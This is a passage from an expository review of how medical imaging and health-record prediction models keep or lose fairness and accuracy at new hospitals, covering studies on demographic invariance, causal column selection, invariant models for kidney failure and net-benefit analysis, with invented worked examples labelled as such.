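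That benefit was unreliable. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the gap on MIMIC correlated negatively with the gap elsewhere, so the networks that were fairest on MIMIC tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak. The correlations ranged from −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race to 0.98 for effusion and age.

One network shows how a gap can appear. It had learned to recognise "no finding" on CheXpert, where it wrongly called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC this error became 3.9 points more common among women and 0.8 points more common among men, so the gap grew from 0.1 to 3.2 points. In general,

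gap at the target = gap at the source + change for women − change for men

Training at the source can make the first term small, but it can't directly control the other two, which depend on how the new hospital's patients and images differ from the source's.

### Several arrows at once

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, worked out which of these differences matter. Their causal graphs contain a node for the hospital, much like the square node that Butler and colleagues use. An arrow from this node to the demographic attributes means that the patient mix differs between hospitals. An arrow to the disease means that people of the same age and sex have different diseases, or that doctors label them differently. An arrow to the measurement means that the same disease looks different in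 the same kind of patient. Gaps between groups in the rates of missed disease and false alarms are sure to stay the same at the second hospital if the measurement has the same distribution at both hospitals among patients with the same disease status and attributes. This condition holds when only the patient mix differs, but not when there is an arrow to the measurement.

The team tests for each arrow using data from both hospitals. For example, to find out whether the hospital affects the disease directly, they weight the patients so that age and sex have the same distribution at both hospitals, then compare how often each disease occurs. For images, they compare the outputs of a trained network because comparing pixels would not work. When they split a single dataset at random, the test falsely detected a shift in about 5% of cases, as intended. It also detected the shift they created by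 removing young patients with one skin condition.

They applied this to a network that sorts skin conditions into 27 categories. It had trained on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two American states. On other American cases, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points, so the network would have passed most fairness checks. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the difference was 12.86 points. (A prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the network's top three.)

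The Colombian patients were older than the US patients, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. The frequencies of three conditions still differed significantly after adjustment for age and sex. The images also differed. Among older women with one common type of growth, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

The second application used intensive-care records from Boston to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days. The source was 17,641 patients in general units, and the target was 10,442 patients in cardiac units of the same hospital. The ranking of age groups by accuracy differed between the two, although the largest gap between groups was about 7 points in both. For patients aged 45 to 64, accuracy was below average in the general units and above average in the cardiac ones. The tests showed that the type of unit affected the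 patient mix, other illnesses and treatments. This is unsurprising, because the reason for admission influences all three and the model did not include it.

Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions so that error rates in the general units were the same at every age. In those units, the accuracy gap between age groups fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, it rose to 11.4 points, and the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.16. The adjustment had been fitted to the general units' pattern of errors, which differed from the pattern in the cardiac units.

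The tests need diagnoses from the new hospital, and with a small sample they can miss an arrow in the causal graph. A significant result is a reason to distrust a fairness guarantee, but the guarantee may still fail when the result isn't significant.

### Choosing a model without target data

A developer who has only source data must still pick one network from many. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing. They discarded every network that failed the 5% limit on AUROC, then applied each rule to the rest using source data alone. For each rule, they measured how much the chosen network's gap at the outside hospital exceeded the smallest gap that any network achieved there, and averaged this difference over 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute.

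Choosing the network whose features predicted the attribute least accurately was the best rule, ahead of the more obvious one of choosing the network with the smallest gap at the source hospital. Among the training methods, the adversary for marginal independence produced the smallest average gap at other hospitals, even when the team picked each method's network by its gap at the source. A plausible explanation is that a small gap at the source can come from two errors that happen to cancel there, as with the adjusted intensive-care model, whereas a network with little information about age is less able to rely on it at any hospital.

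The published p-values make this evidence look stronger than it is. The comparison between the two rules has a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴, which a rank test on 42 results per rule cannot produce. The test evidently treated 1,000 random resamplings of those results as separate observations, and more resamplings would have made the p-value even smaller. The 42 combinations also overlap, since they share networks and images. CheXpert is the only outside collection that records race, so only 8 of the 42 combinations involve race, all from one hospital. The ranking is a sensible default for age and sex, but the evidence for using it for race is weaker.

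### When equal representations erase real differences

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue against the aim of making models demographically invariant. They object to marginal independence because it forces a model to make errors when prevalence differs between groups. For "no finding" in MIMIC, prevalence differs by 41 percentage points between patients under 40 and those over 80, so the error rates for the two groups would have to add up to at least 41 points.

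Their objection to conditional independence is more interesting because it applies even if the disease is equally common in both groups. The sick patients in one group may be more severely ill than those in the other, as with the ultrasound clinics that scan patients at different stages. The network then has to give patients of different severity the same features.

The following numbers are invented to show the effect. Suppose 130 women and 130 men have an X-ray, and 30 of each are sick. The image shows a sign with a strength from 0 to 4. Men come to the hospital later, so their disease is one step more advanced. Ten healthy people of each sex show a faint sign for harmless reasons. The last two columns give the risks predicted by a model that satisfies conditional independence.

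| Strength of the sign | Women: sick, healthy | Men: sick, healthy | Risk from the sign alone | Invariant score, women | Invariant score, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 90 | 0, 90 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 10, 10 | 0, 10 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 10, 0 | 100% | – | 100% |

In both sexes, the model now gives a score of 50% to a third of the sick and a tenth of the healthy, and 100% to the other two thirds of the sick, so it passes the test. But a man and a woman who both have a sign of strength 2 get different scores, although both are certainly sick. To make the groups' scores look alike, the model has to treat similar patients differently, which is close to what people wanted to prevent when they asked for invariance.

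The invariant model also makes more mistakes. A model that flags everyone with a sign of strength 2 or more misses ten sick women and no men. The invariant model misses ten women and ten men if it flags only scores above 50%. If it also flags scores of exactly 50%, it finds everyone who is sick but adds 20 false alarms. Any model with equal error rates in the two sexes must make at least 20 errors on these patients. At least ten errors are unavoidable with the women's images, and the men's results must be made equally bad, which researchers call levelling down.

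Petersen and colleagues point out that a hospital can equalise error rates without equalising the features or the scores. In this example, it could require a sign of strength 3 before flagging a man. This causes the same 20 errors, but the score for a man with a sign of strength 2 would still indicate that he is certainly sick, and a doctor could overrule the threshold. They also argue that encoding demographic information can be useful. A network might learn, on a continuous scale, the aspects of sex or ancestry that affect the image, which could suit patients who fall between the usual categories.

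These arguments concern strict invariance. Petersen and colleagues accept that a milder penalty, which discourages a network from encoding more about a group than the task requires, may help. This is similar to the rule that did best in the Yang study, which was to choose the network that encodes the least demographic information among those that still diagnose well. The disagreement matters most when a developer keeps removing information after the AUROC has begun to fall.

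### Missed diagnoses and the shared threshold

But the unrestricted models already treat groups unequally, in ways that leave sick people undiagnosed. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined CheXzero, a foundation model, meaning one that serves as a starting point for many tasks. It learned from MIMIC X-rays and their written reports, without diagnostic labels. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, or better, but its rate of missed disease varied more between groups than theirs did. On PadChest, the gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of 48 findings.

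CheXzero also encoded more demographic information than radiologists could see in the images. A simple classifier using its features identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients under 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists who looked at the same 480 images did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and little better than guessing on race.

On MIMIC, the model most often missed disease in women, patients under 40 and Black patients. These groups also have a higher share of normal X-rays, according to the preprint's prevalence figures. No finding appears in 43% of women's images and 37% of men's, and in 44% of Black patients' images and 35% of White patients'. A model that treats youth, sex or race as evidence of health would produce this pattern of errors.

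A model with accurate risk estimates and a single cut-off can also miss disease more often in young patients. If an image gives no evidence either way, the MIMIC frequencies imply a 64% chance of being healthy for a patient under 40 and a 23% chance for a patient over 80. With a cut-off of 50%, the model calls all the young patients with such images healthy, including the 36% who are ill. It calls none of the old patients healthy, so it misses disease only among the young.

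*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) locates the problem in this shared cut-off. Across 299 models, it found no significant difference in AUROC between races on either MIMIC or CheXpert, but the false-positive rate differed significantly between races in 259 of the models on MIMIC and 140 on CheXpert. Changing the pre-training data for the encoder, the part that turns an image into features, made little difference. The median gap in false-positive rate was 0.089 after pre-training on unaltered data and 0.096 after pre-training on racially balanced data. It was 0.092 when demographic terms were deleted from the reports used in pre-training and 0.102 when the reports named the patient's race, sex and age band.

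This strongly suggests that changing the cut-off may do more than changing the pre-training data. It doesn't show that the models avoid demographic shortcuts. If a model added the same amount to the score of every patient in one group, the order of patients within that group would stay the same, and so would the group's AUROC, but many of those patients would cross the cut-off.

Another recent study, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026), removed the information directly. It used a linear transformation to erase sex, race and age from the features of three foundation models, so that no linear classifier could recover these attributes from the data used to fit the transformation. On CheXpert, this did reduce the differences between age groups in how often disease was missed, but it did not improve privacy, which is another reason developers give for removing demographic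 data. An attacker could tell whether a patient had been in the training set just as easily as before. That risk depended much more on the classifier placed on top of the features. With one foundation model, replacing a small neural network with a linear classifier reduced the attacker's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.694, with almost no change in diagnostic performance. The erasure was an analytical experiment fitted on all the sampled patients, including those in the test set, and the study did not test the altered models at a new hospital.

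These findings don't settle which attributes a model should ignore. Yang and colleagues warn that a demographic attribute shouldn't be treated as a shortcut when it helps to cause the disease, as sex does with breast cancer and age does with much heart disease. They suggest matching the model's reliance on an attribute to that attribute's true causal effect. For race, the effect may be indirect, through income or living conditions, and may differ between regions or decades. A network that relies on race can therefore be accurate for patients in Boston, where it was trained, but inaccurate for patients in another city. Yang and colleagues leave it to the people who deploy the model to decide whether to use race as a stand-in for such causes.

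## Risk models built on health records: tests in which the unrestricted model won

A model trained on health records usually receives a patient's age and race as columns of data, along with diagnoses, test results and insurance details, whereas a network trained on images must infer age and race from the image. Developers of a health-record model can leave out any column they distrust. One popular rule is to keep only the causes of the outcome, on the theory that causes work the same way everywhere while other associations vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this rule on 16 prediction tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* and found that it didn't help in any of them.

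### Sixteen tasks and three sets of columns

Eight of the tasks concern health, and the others concern topics such as income, voting and public benefits. Each task divides people into a source group and a target group by a recorded characteristic. The target group is people who are overweight or obese in the hypertension task, and patients with Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people, in the task on death in hospital. The diabetes task divides people by race, and the sepsis task divides them by length of stay in intensive care.

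Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns with the help of published research and a doctor. They called a column causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The arguably causal columns include these, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome or may both affect it and be affected by it. A column is anticausal if the outcome almost certainly affects it. For diabetes, the causal columns were sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The arguably causal set also included body weight, diet and exercise. High blood pressure, heart disease and stroke were anticausal.

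| Health task | All columns | Arguably causal (including causal) | Causal | Anticausal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Readmission to hospital | 46 | 42 | 5 | – |
| Childhood lead | 7 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
| Use of health care | 218 | 129 | 20 | – |

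For each set of columns, they trained up to 23 kinds of model with 50 settings each. They picked the version of each kind that was most accurate on held-out source data and tested it on both populations.

Within the margin of error, models that used all the columns were the most accurate at both the source and the target in all 16 tasks. Models that used the arguably causal columns likewise did at least as well as those that used only the causal ones in every task. In seven tasks, the models with only the causal columns did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

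The causal columns did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from source to target when the model used all the columns. It fell less with the causal columns only for death in hospital, because the model there predicted the more common outcome.

Five tasks, including diabetes and hypertension, had anticausal columns. On their own, these columns were no more accurate at the source than a constant prediction, and in two tasks they did extremely badly at the target. Yet adding them to the causal columns improved target accuracy in all five.

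Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some columns, so they also tested removing or adding one column at a time. For 14 of the tasks, they tried 500 random subsets of columns too. The only subsets that significantly beat the full set were in a task that predicted whether pupils would answer a question correctly, and all of them left out the column for the skill that the question tested. Leaving it out may have helped because the mix of skills differed greatly between schools. But the skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the rule of keeping the causes would have retained it.

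### How far the result applies to a nuisance variable

Keeping only causes is a different constraint from ignoring V. In the two-scanner example, the shadow is an effect of pneumonia, so the rule would discard it along with the scanner. The rule would also keep age and sex, which developers sometimes want a model to ignore. It can remove far more information than ignoring V does: for death in hospital, it left age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, with nothing about how ill the patient was. The worse performance of a model that loses 7,486 columns is therefore little evidence of how a model would perform after losing one.

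Tests that removed a single column come closer to making a model ignore one confounder. In the sepsis task, the full set and the arguably causal set differ only in the hospital column, and Nastl and Hardt list it among the columns whose removal significantly lowered target accuracy. Removing the state of residence had the same effect in the hypertension task. But the sepsis target differed from the source in length of stay, and the hypertension target differed in body weight. Neither test moved the model to a new hospital or state, where one would expect these columns to make predictions worse.

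Eight of the tasks, including three with hospital patients, had several source populations. On these, Nastl and Hardt also tested invariant risk minimisation, REx and other methods that look for a relation shared by all the sources, so the source population serves as V. None of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal columns. This is more direct evidence against invariance training, although the winning models were not always strictly unrestricted. The comparison with all the columns also included models trained with adversaries or penalties that discourage differences between populations.

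Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had reported a similar result earlier, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They ran nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art.

### Why the extra columns helped

One explanation is that the associations changed too little between source and target. In the theory behind the rule, a model using only the causes has the smallest worst-case error when the other columns can change without limit, a result similar to the worst-case theorem of Veitch and colleagues. This guarantee doesn't cover mild changes. In the two-scanner example, the unrestricted model performs better unless the scanner's accuracy falls to 80% or below. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, the causal columns performed better only when the change was large and affected only the anticausal columns.

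They also point out that if each population is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on what is in the record, because people with identical records then have the same risk in every population. It can fail if the weights also depend on the outcome. For example, the two-scanner hospitals are reweighted versions of each other, but the weights depend on the combination of scanner and disease, and the best classifier reverses from one hospital to the other.

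A second explanation is that important causes are missing from the records. The theory assumes that the model's inputs include every direct cause of the outcome. If they don't, even the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome may change from place to place.

The third explanation follows from the second, because a column that is not a cause can stand in for a missing cause. Suppose that poverty, which is not in the records, raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 50%. At the source, 20% of patients are poor, and at the target 60% are. A model with no information about poverty predicts the source average of 18% for everyone, although the average risk at the target is 34%. Now suppose the records also have a column for a welfare benefit that has no effect on the disease but is received by 90% of poor patients and 10% of the others.

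| Patients | Risk predicted by a model trained at the source | True risk at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the benefit | 38% | 47% |
| Don't receive it | 11% | 16% |
| All target patients | 27% | 34% |

The association between benefit and disease isn't stable, because the risk in both groups changed, so a method that requires a stable association would reject the benefit column. But using the column roughly halves the error in the average and helps separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. It would make the predictions worse only if the new region gave the benefit to different people.

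### The case for blaming hidden confounding

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, turn this third explanation into a general argument. Let U be an unrecorded variable whose distribution differs between populations. If U affects the measurement X only through the disease Y, sick patients have the same distribution of measurements in every population. If U affects Y only through X, patients with the same measurement have the same risk in every population. Most methods for new populations assume that one of these two patterns holds. If U affects X and Y directly, both can fail. The relation between X and Y then stays constant only among patients with the same U, and a model without access to U can't use it.

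They illustrate this with a simulation in which Y rises with X within every population, but populations with a high average X have a low average Y because U differs between them. A linear model trained on X alone learned that Y falls as X rises, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Invariant risk minimisation, REx and a method that minimises the error in the worst-off group made similar mistakes. The linear model learned the right direction once it was also given summary statistics of X for each population, such as the mean and the quantiles. Adding a column related to U improved it further, and adding U itself worked best.

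A developer can calculate these summary statistics for a new hospital without any diagnoses. In this respect, the remedy is like the adaptation methods in the section on electrocardiograms, which also use unlabelled data from the new population.

The theoretical part of the argument uses mutual information. Let V be the population a patient belongs to and φ(X) the model's representation of the record. Reddy and colleagues measure lack of invariance by I(φ(X);V|Y), which is zero under conditional independence. They measure how informative the representation is within each population by I(φ(X);Y|V). A standard identity connects the two:

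I(φ(X);Y) = I(φ(X);Y|V) + I(φ(X);V) − I(φ(X);V|Y)

The left-hand side is the information that the representation carries about the disease when all populations are pooled. The last term reduces this total, and conditional independence removes that term. But a penalty that also suppresses useful features lowers the first term, so the total may still fall. Reddy and colleagues conclude that invariance is necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also learn relations specific to each population. They limit this advice to cases where V is not sensitive, because relations specific to a group can lead to unfair predictions.

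In experiments on simulated and real tabular data, they report that hidden confounding is common in the standard benchmarks and that adding informative non-causal columns improves performance in new populations. They also find that models that learn more population-specific relations tend to be more accurate in both the source and target populations. This correlation fits their theory, but better models may simply extract more from every column. Hidden confounders are unrecorded, so the evidence that they are common has to be indirect. The argument is a good explanation of how Nastl and Hardt's results could arise, but it doesn't establish that they arose this way in each of the 16 tasks.

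### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer a different reading in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Across many popular benchmarks, models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Models that rely on spurious associations should break this pattern, so Salaudeen and colleagues argue that these benchmarks don't test robustness to such associations. In a benchmark that does, they argue, the associations must change in ways that reduce target accuracy.

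The two-scanner example shows how the criterion works. Suppose each model in a series follows the scanner for a randomly chosen share p of patients and the shadow for the rest. Its source accuracy is 80 + 10p per cent. If the scanner is right for 85% of target patients, target accuracy is 80 + 5p per cent, so the models that rely most on the scanner do best in both places. If the scanner is right for only 50%, target accuracy is 80 − 30p per cent, and the source test ranks the models in the reverse of their target order. A benchmark can't reveal any benefit from ignoring the scanner if the scanner is still more accurate than the shadow in the target.

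This is a good reason not to treat the success of unrestricted models on such benchmarks as proof that spurious associations are harmless, but it doesn't show that harmful changes are common. Excluding every benchmark on which the unrestricted model does well leaves only those on which it does badly, and a hospital needs to know which kind its future patients will resemble. Nastl and Hardt think the burden is on advocates of causal methods to produce real datasets where these methods succeed. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warns against assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy after deployment. Both positions are compatible with the results so far, which come mostly from mild changes.

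Average accuracy can also hide harm to some patients. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) presents a method that searches target data for subsets in which source and target accuracy do not rise together, and reports finding coherent ones in widely used benchmarks. In the two-scanner example, the unrestricted model's errors were all on patients who went against the trend. A search designed to find failures will tend to find some, so these subsets are better evidence of which patients the model gets wrong than of its overall accuracy.

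Unrestricted training can also work despite large changes if the source data contain examples of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes tests on coloured digits in which colour had the opposite association with the label in one population. Standard methods failed on that population when every training population had the usual association, and adding another such training population didn't fix this. Adding one with the reversed association brought the worst accuracy much closer to typical accuracy. A large training set is therefore less reassuring if all its hospitals have the same practices.

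### Kidney failure: a test that the restricted model won

Knight, Jobe and Duan (2025), in *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models*, report a result that goes the other way. They predicted end-stage renal disease, or complete kidney failure, from health records in All of Us, an American research programme. V was the state in which a patient lived. Their method assumes that some of the columns have the same effect in every state:

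log-odds of Y = θ_V + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …

Only the constant θ_V may differ between states. The developers don't need to know in advance which columns qualify, or whether those columns are causes or effects of the disease.

The method finds them by examining prediction errors state by state. Suppose a billing code goes with kidney failure in New York but not in Pennsylvania. A pooled model gives the code an intermediate weight, so it underestimates the risk of New Yorkers with the code and overestimates that of Pennsylvanians. These errors can cancel in the pooled data. Training therefore minimises

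pooled loss + λ × average over states of Σⱼ aⱼ² gⱼ²

where gⱼ is the average product of column j and the prediction error in one state, and aⱼ, between 0 and 1, determines how far the model uses the column. Squaring gⱼ within each state prevents the errors from cancelling, so the model has to reduce aⱼ for the billing code. A further penalty pushes each aⱼ towards 0 or 1. An earlier method with the same aim had to try every possible subset, which for the study's 51 columns means more than two million billion. A robust version replaces the averages over states with medians, so that one faulty source can't dominate.

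All the patients had an estimated kidney filtration rate below 60, a sign of kidney damage. The columns contained demographic details and counts of diagnoses and other coded entries from the year before each patient's first recorded creatinine test, which measures kidney function from a blood sample.

| State | Role | Developed kidney failure | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Source | 14 | 266 |
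| Massachusetts | Source | 10 | 207 |
| New York | Source | 19 | 118 |
| Illinois | Target | 41 | 378 |
| Texas | Target | 16 | 256 |

The comparison model was a logistic regression on the pooled source data, with a penalty on large coefficients. In a second experiment, Knight and colleagues added patients from California to the source data and flipped each patient's diagnosis with probability one half. The table gives the AUROC.

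| Target and source data | Pooled model | Invariant model | Robust invariant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Texas | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Illinois, with corrupted source added | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Texas, with corrupted source added | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

With clean data, the invariant model gained six points in Illinois and nine in Texas. The evidence is weak because few patients developed kidney failure. A standard formula gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.04 in Illinois and 0.07 in Texas, so chance could account for either gain. The comparison also covers only the target states, so it does not measure how much accuracy the invariant model lost at the source.

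Even if the gains are real, invariance may not have caused them. The invariant model ended up using five columns, including creatinine, type 1 diabetes with kidney disease, and bacteria in the blood. The pooled model could use all 51, with only 43 cases to learn from, so it could easily have fit accidental patterns. A pooled model limited to a few columns, without the invariance penalty, would show how much of the gain came from using fewer columns.

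Strict invariance can fail when one data source is corrupted. In simulations with one faulty source, the plain method's median error in estimating the coefficients was 5.385. This equals the length of the true coefficient vector (2, 3, 4), so the method had evidently set every coefficient to zero. It did so because no column had the same effect in the faulty source as in the others. The robust version avoided this, and it is the safer choice for a team that can't vouch for every hospital's data.

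The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Nastl and Hardt's stricter rule might have excluded creatinine, a marker of kidney damage, but Knight and colleagues could keep it because it predicted kidney failure similarly in each source state. The invariant model also has no value of θ_V for a new state, so a doctor who needs risks as percentages would have to estimate θ_V from local data.

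### When to leave a column out

These results support starting a records-based model with every column that will be available at the time of prediction. Discarding columns merely because they aren't causes is likely to lower accuracy at both source and target, at least when the new patients differ about as much as those in the 16 tasks. The model that does best at the source is then usually a sensible choice, as with the chest X-ray networks that Yang and colleagues tested at outside hospitals. Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy, including a version that gives both outcomes equal weight, so their study provides less evidence about whether predicted risks remain calibrated.

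Developers have a stronger case for removing a column when they can name the clinical practice that links it to the outcome and expect that practice to change. Nastl and Hardt themselves give an example from the 1990s, when researchers used records from 78 American hospitals to find pneumonia patients whose risk of death was low enough for doctors to treat them at home. Patients with asthma seemed to be at low risk only because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept them alive. A model that learned this association would recommend treating such patients at home, without the care that had made their risk look low. Leaving asthma out would prevent that error, but the model could not then account for any extra risk that asthma poses at home.

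Redefining the input columns is sometimes the better remedy. Nastl and Hardt also describe models trained on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002, which became much less accurate after the hospital changed its information system in 2008. Other models were trained on broader clinical concepts, which grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity. This grouping kept the medical information and removed only the details of how one system had stored it, and these models stayed surprisingly accurate after the change.

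## How a hospital can weigh the loss against the gain

A hospital that must choose between an unrestricted and an invariant model needs to know which would do its patients more good. Accuracy treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, and AUROC ignores what doctors do with the result. *Net benefit* starts from the decision to treat. It is the number of true positives per patient minus a weighted number of false positives per patient:

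net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. The weight w is the odds at the treatment threshold, the lowest risk at which a doctor would treat.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains the threshold with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. For this doctor, missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so w is 1/9 and nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

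A hospital can also derive a threshold from a treatment's benefits and harms. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of the people who take it. At a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so doctors should prescribe it only above that risk. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

### The two scanners again

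This example uses the yes-or-no predictions of the two-scanner models, but with 20% of patients having the disease and doctors treating above a 10% risk. At its home hospital, the unrestricted model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Both fall to 50% at another hospital, where half of the patients are on each scanner whether or not they have the disease. The invariant model has 80% for both measures at both hospitals. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are sick.

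| Strategy | Sick patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model at home | 180 | 80 | 0.171 |
| Unrestricted model elsewhere | 100 | 400 | 0.056 |
| Invariant model, either place | 160 | 160 | 0.142 |
| Treat everyone | 200 | 800 | 0.111 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the home hospital, the unrestricted model's 80 false positives offset about nine of its 180 true positives, so its result is as good as finding 171 sick patients with no false positives. Compared with this model, one that ignores the scanner loses the equivalent of 29 true positives per 1,000 patients at home and gains 87 at the other hospital. There, where the scanner doesn't improve predictions, the unrestricted model is also worse than using no model and treating everyone.

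Let p be the chance that the home association holds where doctors will use the model. The two models have the same expected net benefit when

0.171p + 0.056(1 − p) = 0.142

which gives p = 75%. (This is the accuracy break-even of r = 0.8 in another form.) A hospital that is less than 75% sure should choose the invariant model. If the alternative to the home association is a complete reversal, as in the experiments of Puli and colleagues, the hospital would have to be 87.5% sure before the unrestricted model was the better choice.

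### How the threshold changes the choice

| Threshold | Unrestricted, home | Unrestricted, elsewhere | Invariant | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.176 | 0.079 | 0.152 | 0.158 |
| 10% | 0.171 | 0.056 | 0.142 | 0.111 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 0.100 | −0.300 | 0.000 | −0.600 |

The two models break even at p = 75% in every row. The unrestricted model is ahead by ten points in both sensitivity and specificity at home and behind by 30 points in both elsewhere, so changing the weight on false positives scales its advantage and disadvantage by the same factor. But the threshold determines whether a model is worth using. At a threshold of 5%, treating everyone is better than using the invariant model, so the hospital should use the unrestricted model if it is at least 82% sure that the association holds and otherwise treat everyone. At 50%, the invariant model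 is no better than treating no one.

The break-even point depends on the decision threshold when ignoring V affects one kind of error more than the other. Suppose the unrestricted model's sensitivity falls to 50% elsewhere but its specificity stays at 90%, as could happen if it relied on chest drains that undiagnosed patients don't have. The models then break even at p = 64% with a 10% threshold and p = 32% with a 30% threshold. The figure is lower at the 30% threshold because missed cases count for less relative to false alarms, and the invariant model has more false alarms.

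These tables keep each patient's yes-or-no answer fixed. If a model predicts risks instead, the patients it flags depend on the threshold, so the team has to recalculate sensitivity and specificity at each one. Vickers and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit across the range of thresholds a reasonable doctor might use, and choosing the model that is best across that range. For prostate biopsies they stop at 20%, because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before doing one.

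### Is the ranking wrong, or only the percentages?

Net benefit depends on calibration as well as on how well the model ranks patients by risk. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking doesn't change, but a man with a 40% risk of dangerous cancer is told his risk is 4% and declines the biopsy.

Either problem can arise at a new hospital even if no spurious association changes, because its patients differ. The causal direction of the prediction helps determine which to expect. When a model infers a disease from its effects, a change in patient mix alters the share of patients who are sick, but sick and healthy patients still produce the same kinds of measurements as before. Sensitivity and specificity at any fixed cut-off therefore stay the same, as does AUROC, but the predicted risks are wrong because they are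 still based on the old prevalence.

When a model that predicts an outcome from its causes is used at a new hospital, the mix of risk factors is different, but patients with the same risk factors have the same risk as before, so its predicted risks remain correct. Its AUROC can change, because patients are easier to rank when their risks differ widely. Diagnostic models should therefore tend to keep their discrimination (ability to rank patients) and lose calibration, while prognostic models should do the reverse.

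A simulation with three settings shows the pattern. In its diagnostic half, the measurement averages 1 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1, which implies an AUROC of 0.76 in every setting. Prevalence is 20% in a screening programme, 33% in general practice and 50% in a hospital. A measurement of 0.5 is equally likely in sick and healthy patients, so the risk at that value equals the prevalence, which is 20% in the screening programme and 50% in the hospital. In the prognostic half, the average risk is 33% in both general practice and the hospital, but risks vary less in the hospital. As a result, a perfectly calibrated model has an AUROC of about 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in the hospital.

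The evidence from real models is thinner. A review of cardiovascular prediction models provided data for 1,170 comparisons between a model's original AUROC and its AUROC in a later test on other patients. The variance of the relative change was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1), which fits the theory, but only 16 of the comparisons, covering 11 models, were diagnostic. The review had no usable figures on calibration, so only half of the theory could be tested. Real diagnostic models also often include causes of the disease, such as age, and sick patients at a specialist centre may have more severe disease than those elsewhere.

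Still, a team can use the theory when checking a model at a new hospital. If a diagnostic model's AUROC holds up but its predicted risks are wrong, recalibration is probably enough. The hospital multiplies each patient's predicted odds by the odds of disease among its own patients, then divides by the odds of disease where the model was trained. In the simulation, moving from screening to the hospital multiplies the odds by four, which turns a predicted risk of 20% into 50%.

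If AUROC falls, something other than prevalence has changed, possibly the association between V and Y. In the two-scanner example, the unrestricted model's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.65 when the scanner stopped predicting the disease, while the invariant model's stayed at 0.80. Multiplying every patient's odds by the same number won't raise the AUROC, because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

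A prognostic model whose AUROC is lower at a new hospital may need no repair if its predicted risks are still correct and the patients there differ less from one another in risk. If neither the AUROC nor the accuracy of the predicted risks changes, the two hospitals may be too alike for the test to be very informative.

Which loss matters most depends on how the hospital uses the model. An emergency department that must decide whom to see first should look at AUROC. A clinic that prescribes preventive drugs above a fixed risk should look at net benefit, which reflects both ranking and calibration.

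### Questions for the clinical team

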